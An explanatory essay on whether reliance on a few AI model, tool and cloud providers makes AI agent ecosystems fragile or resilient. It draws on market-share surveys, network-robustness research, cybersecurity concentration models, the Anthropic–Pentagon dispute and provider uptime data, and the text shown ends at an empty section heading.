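# Whether provider concentration makes AI agent ecosystems more fragile or more resilient

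## What does it mean for AI agents to depend on a few providers?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps towards it and carries them out by operating other software, with little or no human supervision. For example, an agent can book a flight, whereas a chatbot only explains how to do so. Almost all agents depend on outside suppliers. The firm that sells an agent usually rents the underlying language model from another company, and the agent reaches the outside world through connectors, cloud computers and network services run by still other companies. An agent ecosystem consists of all agents, their suppliers, and the people and firms that use the agents. Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers serve most of the agents, and people disagree about whether it makes the ecosystem more fragile or more resilient.

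The number of AI agents depends on how "agent" is defined. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a product as an agent if it works with little oversight, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes things in its environment instead of only conversing, and copes with new and loosely specified tasks. In practice, this meant that a product could make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, had write access to a computer and could choose which tools to use. Thirty products met these criteria and further ones for prominence and public availability: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work.

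### The layers under an agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a customer emails a complaint. The agent's own code, which often relies on a ready-made software library to run the cycle of planning and acting, puts the complaint into a request to a language model. The request may pass through a gateway, a service that forwards it to whichever model the shop has chosen. It then reaches a foundation model provider, a company that trains a general-purpose model and serves it to others, usually over the internet. The model returns the next step, which is to look up the order. The agent does this by calling a tool, the order database, through a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets any agent connect to any tool without custom code for each pair. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the refund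 has gone out.

Nearly all of this runs on rented cloud computers, and every connection needs network services, such as the domain name system, which turns a server's name into an address. Below, "tool providers" means the suppliers of everything the agent uses besides the model (connectors, protocols, libraries, gateways, data services). If the shop loses any one layer and has no substitute ready, the refund stops.

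A business may not know which model provider it depends on. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze, an agent builder from the customer-management software company HubSpot, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A business that builds on Breeze therefore depends on OpenAI without having signed a contract with it. Nine of the 30 products in the study explicitly let users choose between model providers.

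### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 points, and a market of very many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Two invented markets serve as examples throughout. In the first, three providers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the agents, so the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. In the second, ten providers have 10 percent each, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000.

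Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the largest provider in the first market accounts for 2,500 of its 3,800 points. The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider, which is 38 percent in the first market and 10 percent in the second. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in the first market and 10 in the second.

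### Who counted the models

Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of their 30 agents run on models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The exceptions come from Chinese developers, who use their own models. However, the list doesn't weight products by use, so a little-used enterprise tool counts as much as ChatGPT. It also favours large firms by design, since a valuation of $1 billion was one way to qualify. It leaves out agents built for a single field and agents that companies keep in-house, and it is current to 31 December 2025.

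Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 blueprint for insuring agents, write that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three foundation model providers. They take this figure from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers between 7 and 25 November 2025, who reported what share of their company's AI workloads used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications, compared them with published financial figures where these existed, and treated the result as an estimate of spending. The estimated shares were 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google, a total of 88 percent.

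The number behind "over 80 percent of deployments" is an estimate of what US enterprises pay to call language models from their own software through application programming interfaces (APIs). Most of that software was not agents. In the same report, Tully and colleagues judged that only 16 percent of enterprise deployments and 27 percent of startup deployments were true agents, in which a model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. Most of the others were fixed sequences or simple routing around a single model call. Using the number to estimate a share of agents is a guess. The guess is plausible given what the 30 products run on, but Trout and colleagues themselves list the percentage of agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

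Menlo's estimate has since changed a lot. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published on 3 November, Anthropic has 55 percent of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. The estimate draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the release, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). The three shares alone give an HHI of 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier. The remaining small suppliers could add at most 25 points to the new figure and 144 to the old one. The real market looks much like the first example market and is slightly more concentrated by this measure.

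Two other findings affect how well share of model spending approximates share of agents. Agents now generate 80 percent of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, and they overtook human users there only in February 2026. If OpenRouter's customers are typical, share of spending is a closer approximation than it was in 2025. But spending understates the use of cheap models. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 4 percent of enterprise spending but 19 percent of usage. 岳 attributes this gap to price, with open-source models costing about $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70.

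The provider of an open model can also mean either the company that developed it or a company that hosts it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, develops the Kimi models, which account for 61 percent of the open-source spending, but many other companies can host a copy. If one host has an outage, the others keep running, but any flaw in the model itself is present in every copy.

Other estimates put a different company first. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, found Anthropic in the lead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), written for a16z, an investor in OpenAI, puts OpenAI's share of model spending at about 56 percent. Both firms disclose their stakes. Bias may not be the only reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues surveyed executives at 100 very large companies and left out AI coding startups, and coding is Anthropic's strongest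 market. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for logging what AI applications do, used logs from more than 20,000 organisations and also found OpenAI well ahead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments that businesses make through Ramp, a corporate spending platform.

| Who counted | What they counted | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI from these shares alone |
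|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Model use in customers' logs | Sept 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 3,283 |
| Tully and colleagues | Estimated enterprise API spending | Nov 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| Wang and colleagues | Model spending at 100 large companies | Published Jan 2026 | no figure | about 56% | no figure | about 3,140 |
| Menlo Ventures | Estimated enterprise API spending | Sept 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |
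| Kharazian | Businesses that pay each provider | Oct 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | no figure | undefined |

The last row has no HHI because a business can pay several providers, and many do. In October, 56.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI of some kind. The two providers' shares, 44.8 and 40.6 percent, add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81 percent had three or more model families in testing or production. A company with three suppliers may still run each of its agents on only one of them, so these figures do not show how many agents could switch.

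For the question of fragility it matters little which company leads. In every row one company has 40 percent or more.

### Tools, clouds and the rest

There is less data on the other layers. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support MCP. Six, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. MCP is therefore the dominant standard. A protocol has no central server that can go down, but everyone who uses it is exposed to any mistake in its design.

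Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 count of the platforms on which companies build and coordinate agents. Of the 162 enterprises that named a primary platform, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's. These shares (33, 24 and 11 percent) contribute about 1,770 points to the HHI, and the choices of the other 52 enterprises would raise the total. This layer looks less concentrated than the model layer, but the same three companies appear in both, so an enterprise can depend on one firm for both its model and its platform. Installing a platform is also a poor guide to depending on it, since Marshall found that 69 percent of the enterprises with OpenAI's agent tools made them primary, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's.

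In the cloud layer, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. This figure, too, is a proxy, because it comes from a chart of the whole cloud market. Even if the three had equal shares, they would contribute 1,200 points, more than the entire ten-provider example market, and rival model companies can run on the same cloud. Little can be reported about libraries, gateways and network services, because the share of agents that call the same tools and data sources is also untracked. Individual cases do show that a tool provider can be a hub, meaning a provider on which a large share of agents depends. For example, security researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, that could leak customer records and affected every agent on the platform.

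### Three meanings of "fragile"

People who call an ecosystem fragile may mean that it fails often, that much of it fails at once, or that it recovers slowly. One ecosystem can be more fragile than another by one of these measures and less fragile by a different one. Suppose every provider, large or small, fails once a year for one hour, and no two fail together. A market of three providers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent then has three failures a year, while a market of ten equal providers has ten. The second market fails more often, but the worst failure in the first stops half of all agents, compared with a tenth in the second. Recovery takes an hour in both markets, and the average agent loses one hour a year in both. This example assumes, for simplicity, that a provider's size affects neither its failure rate nor its repair time, and much of the dispute is about whether that is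 true.

The type of failure also matters. In an availability failure, a provider stops answering or answers too slowly to be useful. In an integrity failure, the provider keeps answering, but its outputs are wrong, degraded or tampered with. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a "continuously available and continuously wrong" credit model that misjudges a new group of customers while every uptime monitor shows green.

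Those who see concentration as a source of fragility argue that a thousand firms relying on one provider share a single risk. One outage, bad update or intrusion can reach all of them at once, the competitors who would normally step in are down as well, and insurers cannot spread a loss that hits every client together. Shelby argues that individual firms can neither see this shared dependency nor remove it with their own controls. Those who see concentration as a source of resilience answer that failures are least likely to start at large providers, which can pay for spare capacity, round-the-clock engineers and security teams that small suppliers cannot. When a large provider finds a flaw, one repair protects all its customers, whereas in a fragmented field hundreds of suppliers must each find and fix it, and attackers can target the slowest to do so. Outside testers can also concentrate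 on a handful of models, as Staufer and colleagues point out. On this view, breaking up the field would replace rare, visible failures with frequent small ones that nobody investigates, and would add new failures when different models misinterpret each other.

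## Why might losing one dominant provider be worse than losing any other?

The classic argument that hubs make a system fragile comes from network physics. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In homogeneous networks, every node has roughly the same number of links. In scale-free networks, most nodes have only a few links and a handful of hubs have a great many, a pattern that arises when new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. They then deleted nodes, either at random to imitate accidents or starting with the best-connected to imitate an attack. They measured the average number of steps between surviving nodes and the size of the largest piece of the network that stayed connected.

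Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not lengthen its average path, because a random pick nearly always lands on a node with few links. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled the path length. The homogeneous network broke into small pieces once about 28 percent of its nodes were gone, and it made little difference whether they were chosen at random or by number of links. The scale-free network shrank gradually under random removal, with no such breaking point, but it broke up at 18 percent when the best-connected nodes were removed first.

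Real networks fell apart sooner under attack. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after the attack removed 3 percent of them, fewer than 200, and a sample of the web broke up at 6.7 percent. Yet randomly removing 2.5 percent of the Internet's nodes, several times the actual failure rate of routers, left path lengths unchanged. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, describes a similar pattern in food webs, which fragment after losing about 95 percent of their species at random, but after losing only about 20 percent if the best-connected species are removed first.

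Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Hubs made the network sturdier against accidents than the homogeneous one, and weaker against attack.

### Agents do not route through their provider

Path length matters on the Internet because a message from one node to another passes through the nodes in between. An agent that handles refunds needs its model provider for the next step of its task, not to reach other agents. Each provider and its agents therefore form a star, with the provider in the middle and each agent connected directly to it. The example market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent is three separate stars.

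In a star network, the loss is proportional to the provider's share. If the largest of the three providers disappears, half the agents stop and the other half keep running, provided that the surviving companies can handle any customers who switch to them. By contrast, removing a hub from the Internet lengthens paths even between nodes that had no direct link to it, and removing enough hubs breaks up the whole network. A star has no such tipping point at 3 or 18 percent, so the thresholds that Albert and colleagues found don't predict what would happen to agents.

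An extra link on the Internet adds another possible route, but an extra dependency gives an agent another way to fail. An agent that needs a model, a connector and a cloud stops working if any one of them does. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the agent works about 99.7 percent of the time. Adding a link makes the agent safer only if it leads to a substitute for something the agent already depends on.

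The physics result that networks with hubs tolerate random failures holds for star-shaped networks, but it tells us little about the risk of losing a provider. In a network of 1,000 agents and three providers, a node picked at random is almost certainly an agent, and its failure harms no other agent.

Substitution matters more than anything in the shape of the network. If a provider has share *s*, and a fraction *r* of its agents can switch at once to something that works, the share of agents lost is

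loss = *s* × (1 − *r*)

If a provider with half the market fails and 60 percent of its agents can switch to a working substitute, the ecosystem loses 20 percent of its agents. It loses just as many when a provider with a fifth of the market and no substitutes fails. Market share doesn't show how many agents could switch, and neither does the number of providers a company pays.

### Average loss depends on which providers fail

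Leave substitution aside and suppose that provider *i* has share *sᵢ* and fails *fᵢ* times a year. The average agent then suffers this many failures a year:

*f₁s₁* + *f₂s₂* + … + *fₙsₙ*

The answer depends on how *f* varies with *s*. Suppose first that failures strike providers in proportion to their share. One failure then has a 50 percent chance of striking the largest of the three providers and stopping half the agents, a 30 percent chance of stopping 30 percent, and a 20 percent chance of stopping 20 percent. The expected loss is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, or 38 percent of all agents. With ten equal providers, it would be 10 percent. The expected loss is the sum of the squared shares, which equals the HHI divided by 10,000. Menlo Ventures' estimate for September 2026, an HHI of 4,067, would mean an expected loss of about 41 percent if each provider's share of spending matched its share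 of agents.

If every provider fails once a year, whatever its size, as in the earlier example of hour-long failures, the sum equals the total of the shares, which is 1 in any market. Concentration therefore doesn't affect the average loss.

An attacker who can choose a target will do more damage than either rule implies. The table shows how many failures the average agent has in a year.

| How failures strike | Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent | Ten equal providers |
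|---|---|---|
| Each provider fails once a year | 1 | 1 |
| Ten failures a year, spread in proportion to share | 3.8 | 1 |
| Ten failures a year, all at the largest provider (or at one of the equals) | 5 | 1 |

The lower two rows assume that both markets suffer ten failures in total. That is reasonable for attacks if the supply of attackers is fixed, but less so for accidents such as power cuts and botched updates, since each provider has its own. A real market has both, so the part of its average loss caused by accidents should not depend on concentration, while the part caused by attacks should grow with the HHI. If large providers suffer fewer accidents than small ones, the loss from accidents shrinks as the market concentrates.

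### Why attackers prefer hubs

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, treat cyber risk as the product of threat (the chance that someone attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the damage if it does). They argue that concentration moves attacks from small targets to hubs, can make attacks more likely to succeed, and increases the damage when they do.

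The most straightforward argument is that a dominant provider attracts more attackers, because a working attack on a popular product reaches more victims for the same effort. For years criminals wrote malware for Windows and mostly left the Mac alone, which made the Mac look safer than its engineering warranted. Geer and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Adam O'Donnell in which a rational malware author ignores the Mac until it has at least a sixth of the market.

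Better defences can cancel a larger provider's greater appeal to attackers. Arce (2019), in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition*, restates a result from an earlier model of two rival platforms. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice, the number of users multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds is equal on both platforms, so an attack on either yields the same expected number of victims. If one platform has 75 percent of users and the other 25 percent, and attacks on the smaller succeed 30 percent of the time, attacks on the larger must succeed 10 percent of the time. By this measure, a provider with three times its rival's share is no more attractive a target if attacks on it succeed at most a third as often. Nobody has shown whether large AI providers meet this standard.

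Geer and colleagues calculate that a large provider can be more vulnerable than a small firm, even if it stops a larger share of attacks, when it faces enough of them. A defender who stops a fraction *p* of attacks will stop all of *n* independent attacks with probability *pⁿ*. Suppose a large provider stops 99.9 percent of attacks and a small firm stops 75 percent. If each faces one attack, the small firm would be far safer handing its security to the large provider. If the large provider faces 287 attacks while the small firm still faces one, the two are about equally likely to stop every attack, since 0.999²⁸⁷ is about 0.75. With any more attacks on the provider, the small firm is safer on its own. If the small firm faces two attacks, the break-even point for the large provider rises to 575.

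The calculation covers only a small firm's own risk while attackers are busy elsewhere, so it doesn't show that an ecosystem would be safer without the large provider. If the same 287 attacks were spread evenly over ten small providers that each stop 75 percent of attacks, each provider would face about 29 and have about a 0.02 percent chance of stopping them all. Practically every small provider would be breached, compared with a one-in-four chance of a breach at the single large provider. Small providers are safe in this example only as long as attackers ignore them, and attackers would have less reason to ignore them if there were no large provider to attack.

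The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that attacks are independent, which Geer and colleagues state but do not test. They mention that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million potentially malicious emails a day. If each were an independent attempt with a 0.1 percent chance of success, the department would suffer 36,000 intrusions daily. Most attempts are copies of each other, and a defence that stops one copy stops the rest. If the 287 attacks use only ten distinct methods, and each method either always works or always fails, the large provider has a 99 percent chance of stopping them all.

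Dependence can hurt small firms too. Some attackers look for a technical feature, such as a default password, and break in wherever they find it. Being obscure doesn't protect a small provider from these attacks if it uses the same software library as everyone else.

Layered defences help the hub further, as Geer and colleagues acknowledge. When an intruder has to get past several barriers in sequence, the repeated multiplication favours the defender. Three barriers that each stop 90 percent of attacks let through one in a thousand. A fourth cuts that to one in ten thousand and raises the break-even point from 287 attacks to nearly 2,900. These figures again assume that the barriers fail independently, but one stolen administrator's password may open all four.

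Geer and colleagues are cited for the case against concentration, but they concede that size can improve security. Small financial firms lose more to cyber incidents than large ones, possibly because they spend less on security. An antivirus company with more users has more sensors and spots new malware earlier, a large email service can learn from the spam that millions of people report, and a large content delivery network (a company that serves websites from many locations) has more capacity to absorb a flood of junk traffic. They claim that these gains have a limit and that the volume of attacks on a hub can exceed it. They add that large organisations patch their systems more slowly. They chose their cases mainly for the richness of the data and don't claim that concentration always has these effects.

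Their evidence on impact is easier to accept. In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a provider of domain name services, and temporarily disrupted 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. If each company had run its own name servers, each would have been easier to take offline, but an attack on Airbnb would have left Spotify running. Geer and colleagues also cite figures from two security firms. The median breach cost $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it affected several, about 13 times as much. Multi-party incidents had about eight downstream victims for each organisation where the breach began, so most of the difference comes from the number of victims, as the star picture already implies.

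### When nothing breaks

An agent can lose its provider while every server is running normally. The provider may retire a model, tighten its rules or leave a country, or a government may forbid customers to use the provider. When a provider withdraws a model, the user gets a replacement and has to test the agent again.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what losing a dominant provider involves. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the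 company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

Users had to act fast, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of the agencies that issued final orders to drop Claude did so within hours. On the first day, the General Services Administration removed Claude from the shared platform through which it offers AI models to other agencies. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is much easier to do before losing a provider. An office of the Department of Energy told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted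 Anthropic, worried about the consequences.

The Pentagon itself took much longer. It gave its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported in July that the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. The migration was still under way on 11 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC did not report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude until early October. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to Claude's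 presence in several systems, including the Maven Smart System, a data platform the software company Palantir runs for the military.

The legal position is split, because the government used two laws and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the presidential order and a designation under one procurement law were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

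A separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 remains in force after the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would grant the request.

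The Pentagon needed seven months to switch models, even though it had a deadline, a large budget and at least three alternative suppliers, and the old model kept working during the transition. An outage gives customers no such time to prepare, but it usually ends once engineers repair the fault. After a ban, customers have to wait for a court or replace the provider.

How far a ban reaches also depends on the government's authority, not the provider's market share. Anthropic's customers with no government business could keep their agents running, whereas a technical failure at the company could have stopped those agents too. There is also little sign that Anthropic's size drew the order, which followed a quarrel over contract terms. Concentration matters here mainly because it affects what alternatives the government has. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to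 choose from, and he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A government with only one possible supplier could not have credibly threatened to switch vendors.

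## Do larger AI providers fail less often?

Concentration reduces the average loss from accidents only if large providers have fewer accidents than small ones. There are engineering reasons to expect that they do, and others to expect that they have more.

### How size affects reliability

Much of what keeps a service running costs about the same however many customers it has. Small and large providers both need an engineer on call at night, a set of automated tests and a second data centre, but a small provider has fewer customers to pay for them. A large provider also needs proportionally fewer spare servers to be equally reliable. Suppose every server is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A small provider with one server and one spare has nothing running 0.01 percent of the time, and ten such providers need ten spares. A large provider that needs ten servers and keeps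 only three spares falls short 0.0007 percent of the time, and even then it usually has nine servers running.

Heavy traffic exposes faults sooner. If a bug breaks one request in 10,000, a provider that handles a million requests an hour sees a hundred errors an hour, while one that handles a thousand sees a single error every ten hours and may take it for noise. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system between April and June 2025. Automated monitoring caught about 74 percent of them, and low traffic was among the reasons for late detection.

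About 96 percent of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one deployed model. If other large providers contain faults this well, a provider's market share is the largest share of agents that one of its incidents can stop, and most incidents stop a smaller share.

Customers can also run open models on their own machines, but then they take on the operating work. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyzes 705 failures reported by such users and finds that the main difficulties came from software environments, configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. A large provider solves these problems once for all its customers.

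Size also brings problems. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), a provider may wait months for new GPUs, the specialised chips that run its models, whereas an ordinary web service can add thousands of servers in minutes. A popular launch can therefore bring in more users than the provider can serve. Growth also forces engineers to keep changing the system, and these changes can cause outages. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 began when new monitoring software overloaded the servers that coordinate its computers.

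Large providers often run several products on shared systems. OpenAI had merged its API, ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, into a single platform, and on 25 July 2026 errors hit all three at once. It was the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web (2026).

### What users complain about

The most alarming figures come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a site where people report that a service isn't working for them. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, over the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for the whole period.

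According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI apps had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. Claude therefore accounts for most of the rise. The other three apps had 12 disruption days between them, compared with at most 6 a year earlier.

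ChatGPT had few disruption days, but some were very large. It had four of the five largest days for any AI app, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Its median daily reports were lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, even though use of Codex had grown quickly. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July. In March 2026 it averaged 2,830 a day, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, nearly three times the February level.

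ChatGPT is the best-known of the four apps and had the fewest disruption days, but this is weaker evidence for the large provider than it seems, because the threshold is biased against small and fast-growing services. A service with a median of 50 reports a day has a disruption day at 501, while one with a median of 2,000 needs more than 20,000. If a service's audience grows tenfold and the same share of users complains each day, an ordinary day reaches the old threshold even though reliability hasn't changed.

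This problem is serious for Claude because of its history. The period before mid-July 2025 covers about 196 of the 471 days. If those were its quietest days, the median is roughly the 40th quietest of the remaining 275. In that case, a day in 2026 counted as a disruption if it brought ten times as many reports as a fairly quiet day after Claude had become popular. Some of the 39 days were surely real disruptions, but this method can't show how many.

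Complaints are also a poor measure of downtime. When ChatGPT and Claude both had outages on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports at its peak and Claude about 1,400, although Claude's main incident lasted nearly an hour longer, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records only about 250 complaints for an outage on 19 July that affected users from the United States to Japan. Complaint counts also miss requests that fail while an agent is running unattended, because agents don't file reports on Downdetector.

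### What providers record

Status pages, on which providers log their own incidents, come closer to measuring downtime. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers all the incident reports that three providers had published up to 31 August 2024. OpenAI had published 365, Anthropic 141, and Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters, 36. The totals are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's reports go back to early 2021 and Character.AI's only to October 2023.

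OpenAI, the larger of the two main companies, had lower API availability than Anthropic, at 99.82 percent compared with 99.92 percent. OpenAI also took longer to fix API failures, with a median repair time of 1.23 hours compared with 0.77 hours for Anthropic. Character.AI had the lowest availability of the eight services in the study, at 99.59 percent.

Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but this depends on whether the median or the mean gap between incidents is used. The median gap was 2.04 days for ChatGPT and 1.74 for Claude, while the mean gap was 4.01 days for ChatGPT and 4.79 for Claude. OpenAI's products differed more from each other than from Anthropic's. The median gap was 1.99 days for OpenAI's API and 16.80 days for its Playground, a website for trying out models.

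By 2026 the order of the two companies had reversed. The table combines that study's results with uptime figures from the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), and figures Notebookcheck took from both pages in September.

| Period | Source | OpenAI API | ChatGPT | Anthropic API | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2024 | Chu and colleagues | 99.82% | 99.66% | 99.92% | 99.84% |
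| December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI | 99.99% | 99.91% | no figure | no figure |
| 90 days to 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | no figure | no figure | 99.17% | 98.82% |
| 90 days to 26 August 2026 | Anthropic | no figure | no figure | 99.46% | 99.36% |
| 90 days to early September 2026 | Notebookcheck | 99.94% | 99.64% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The API columns matter most for agents because most agents reach their models through an API. In the last row, OpenAI's API was down for about 1.3 hours in 90 days and Anthropic's for about 10.8 hours. Anthropic's API did worst in the 90 days to 10 June, when it was down for about 18 hours.

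It is hard to say how much of this gap is real, because each company decides what counts as downtime. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. OpenAI's uptime figure for Codex also evidently leaves out some failures. In early September, its page gave Codex 100 percent uptime for the previous 90 days, although that period included the July failure and another incident, a day earlier, that had affected four Codex components.

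Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*, which covers more than 215 online services from October 2025 to February 2026, draws on the same status pages but puts OpenAI's overall uptime at about 99.76 percent, well below OpenAI's own figures for a largely overlapping period. The report estimates uptime from the length and severity of logged incidents.

Incident length can overstate how much a provider's failures disrupt agents. According to Tomas, the founder of the monitoring company IsDown, Anthropic logged 55 incidents in February 2026 and took 307 minutes on average to resolve them. That adds up to about 281 hours, or two-fifths of the month if no incidents overlapped. But many such incidents only raise the error rate of a single model, and agents using other models keep working.

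### How AI compares with older services

Nordic APIs found that the 19 AI services in its sample had more incidents per service than any other category. OpenAI logged 11 incidents in 28 days in January 2026, and its engineers resolved most of them within 30 to 90 minutes. The payments company Stripe listed almost no incidents on its status page and had an estimated uptime of 99.99 percent, while Linear, a project-management tool, reached 99.96 percent.

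Cloud providers fail less often than AI services, but some of their failures last much longer. The median incident across all the services took about 90 minutes to resolve. A fault in an AWS database service on 20 October 2025 spread to 141 other services and caused problems for 22 hours, and an Azure network outage in January 2025 lasted 50 hours. A customer cut off for all 50 hours could have had at most 99.43 percent uptime that year, which is about the same as the Claude app's uptime in the summer of 2026.

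The same pattern appears in Ookla's data. The AWS fault drew more than 315,000 reports in the United States, over four times as many as ChatGPT's worst day. Such failures also affect agents. In November 2026, a Microsoft 365 fault disrupted Claude's access to customers' mail and calendars for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic (2026). Microsoft is a very large and experienced supplier, but an agent that needed those mailboxes could not reach them for a day, whichever model it used.

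*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. This is a cleaner comparison because the same company runs both kinds of service.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to contain an incident (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
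| Incidents that people noticed before automated monitors did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors caught | 25.9 | 74.4 |

AI incidents at Microsoft took about 72 percent longer to contain than incidents in the rest of its cloud, and the difference held for every type of repair. Microsoft's size, engineers and money had not closed the gap. Chen and colleagues attribute much of it to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other systems. But AI services also depend on unusual hardware, and their failures can be harder to diagnose. A garbled answer may come from a worn-out chip, a bad setting, a bug or misuse of the model, so AI incidents may still take longer to contain even after the services mature.

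### Size, age or growth?

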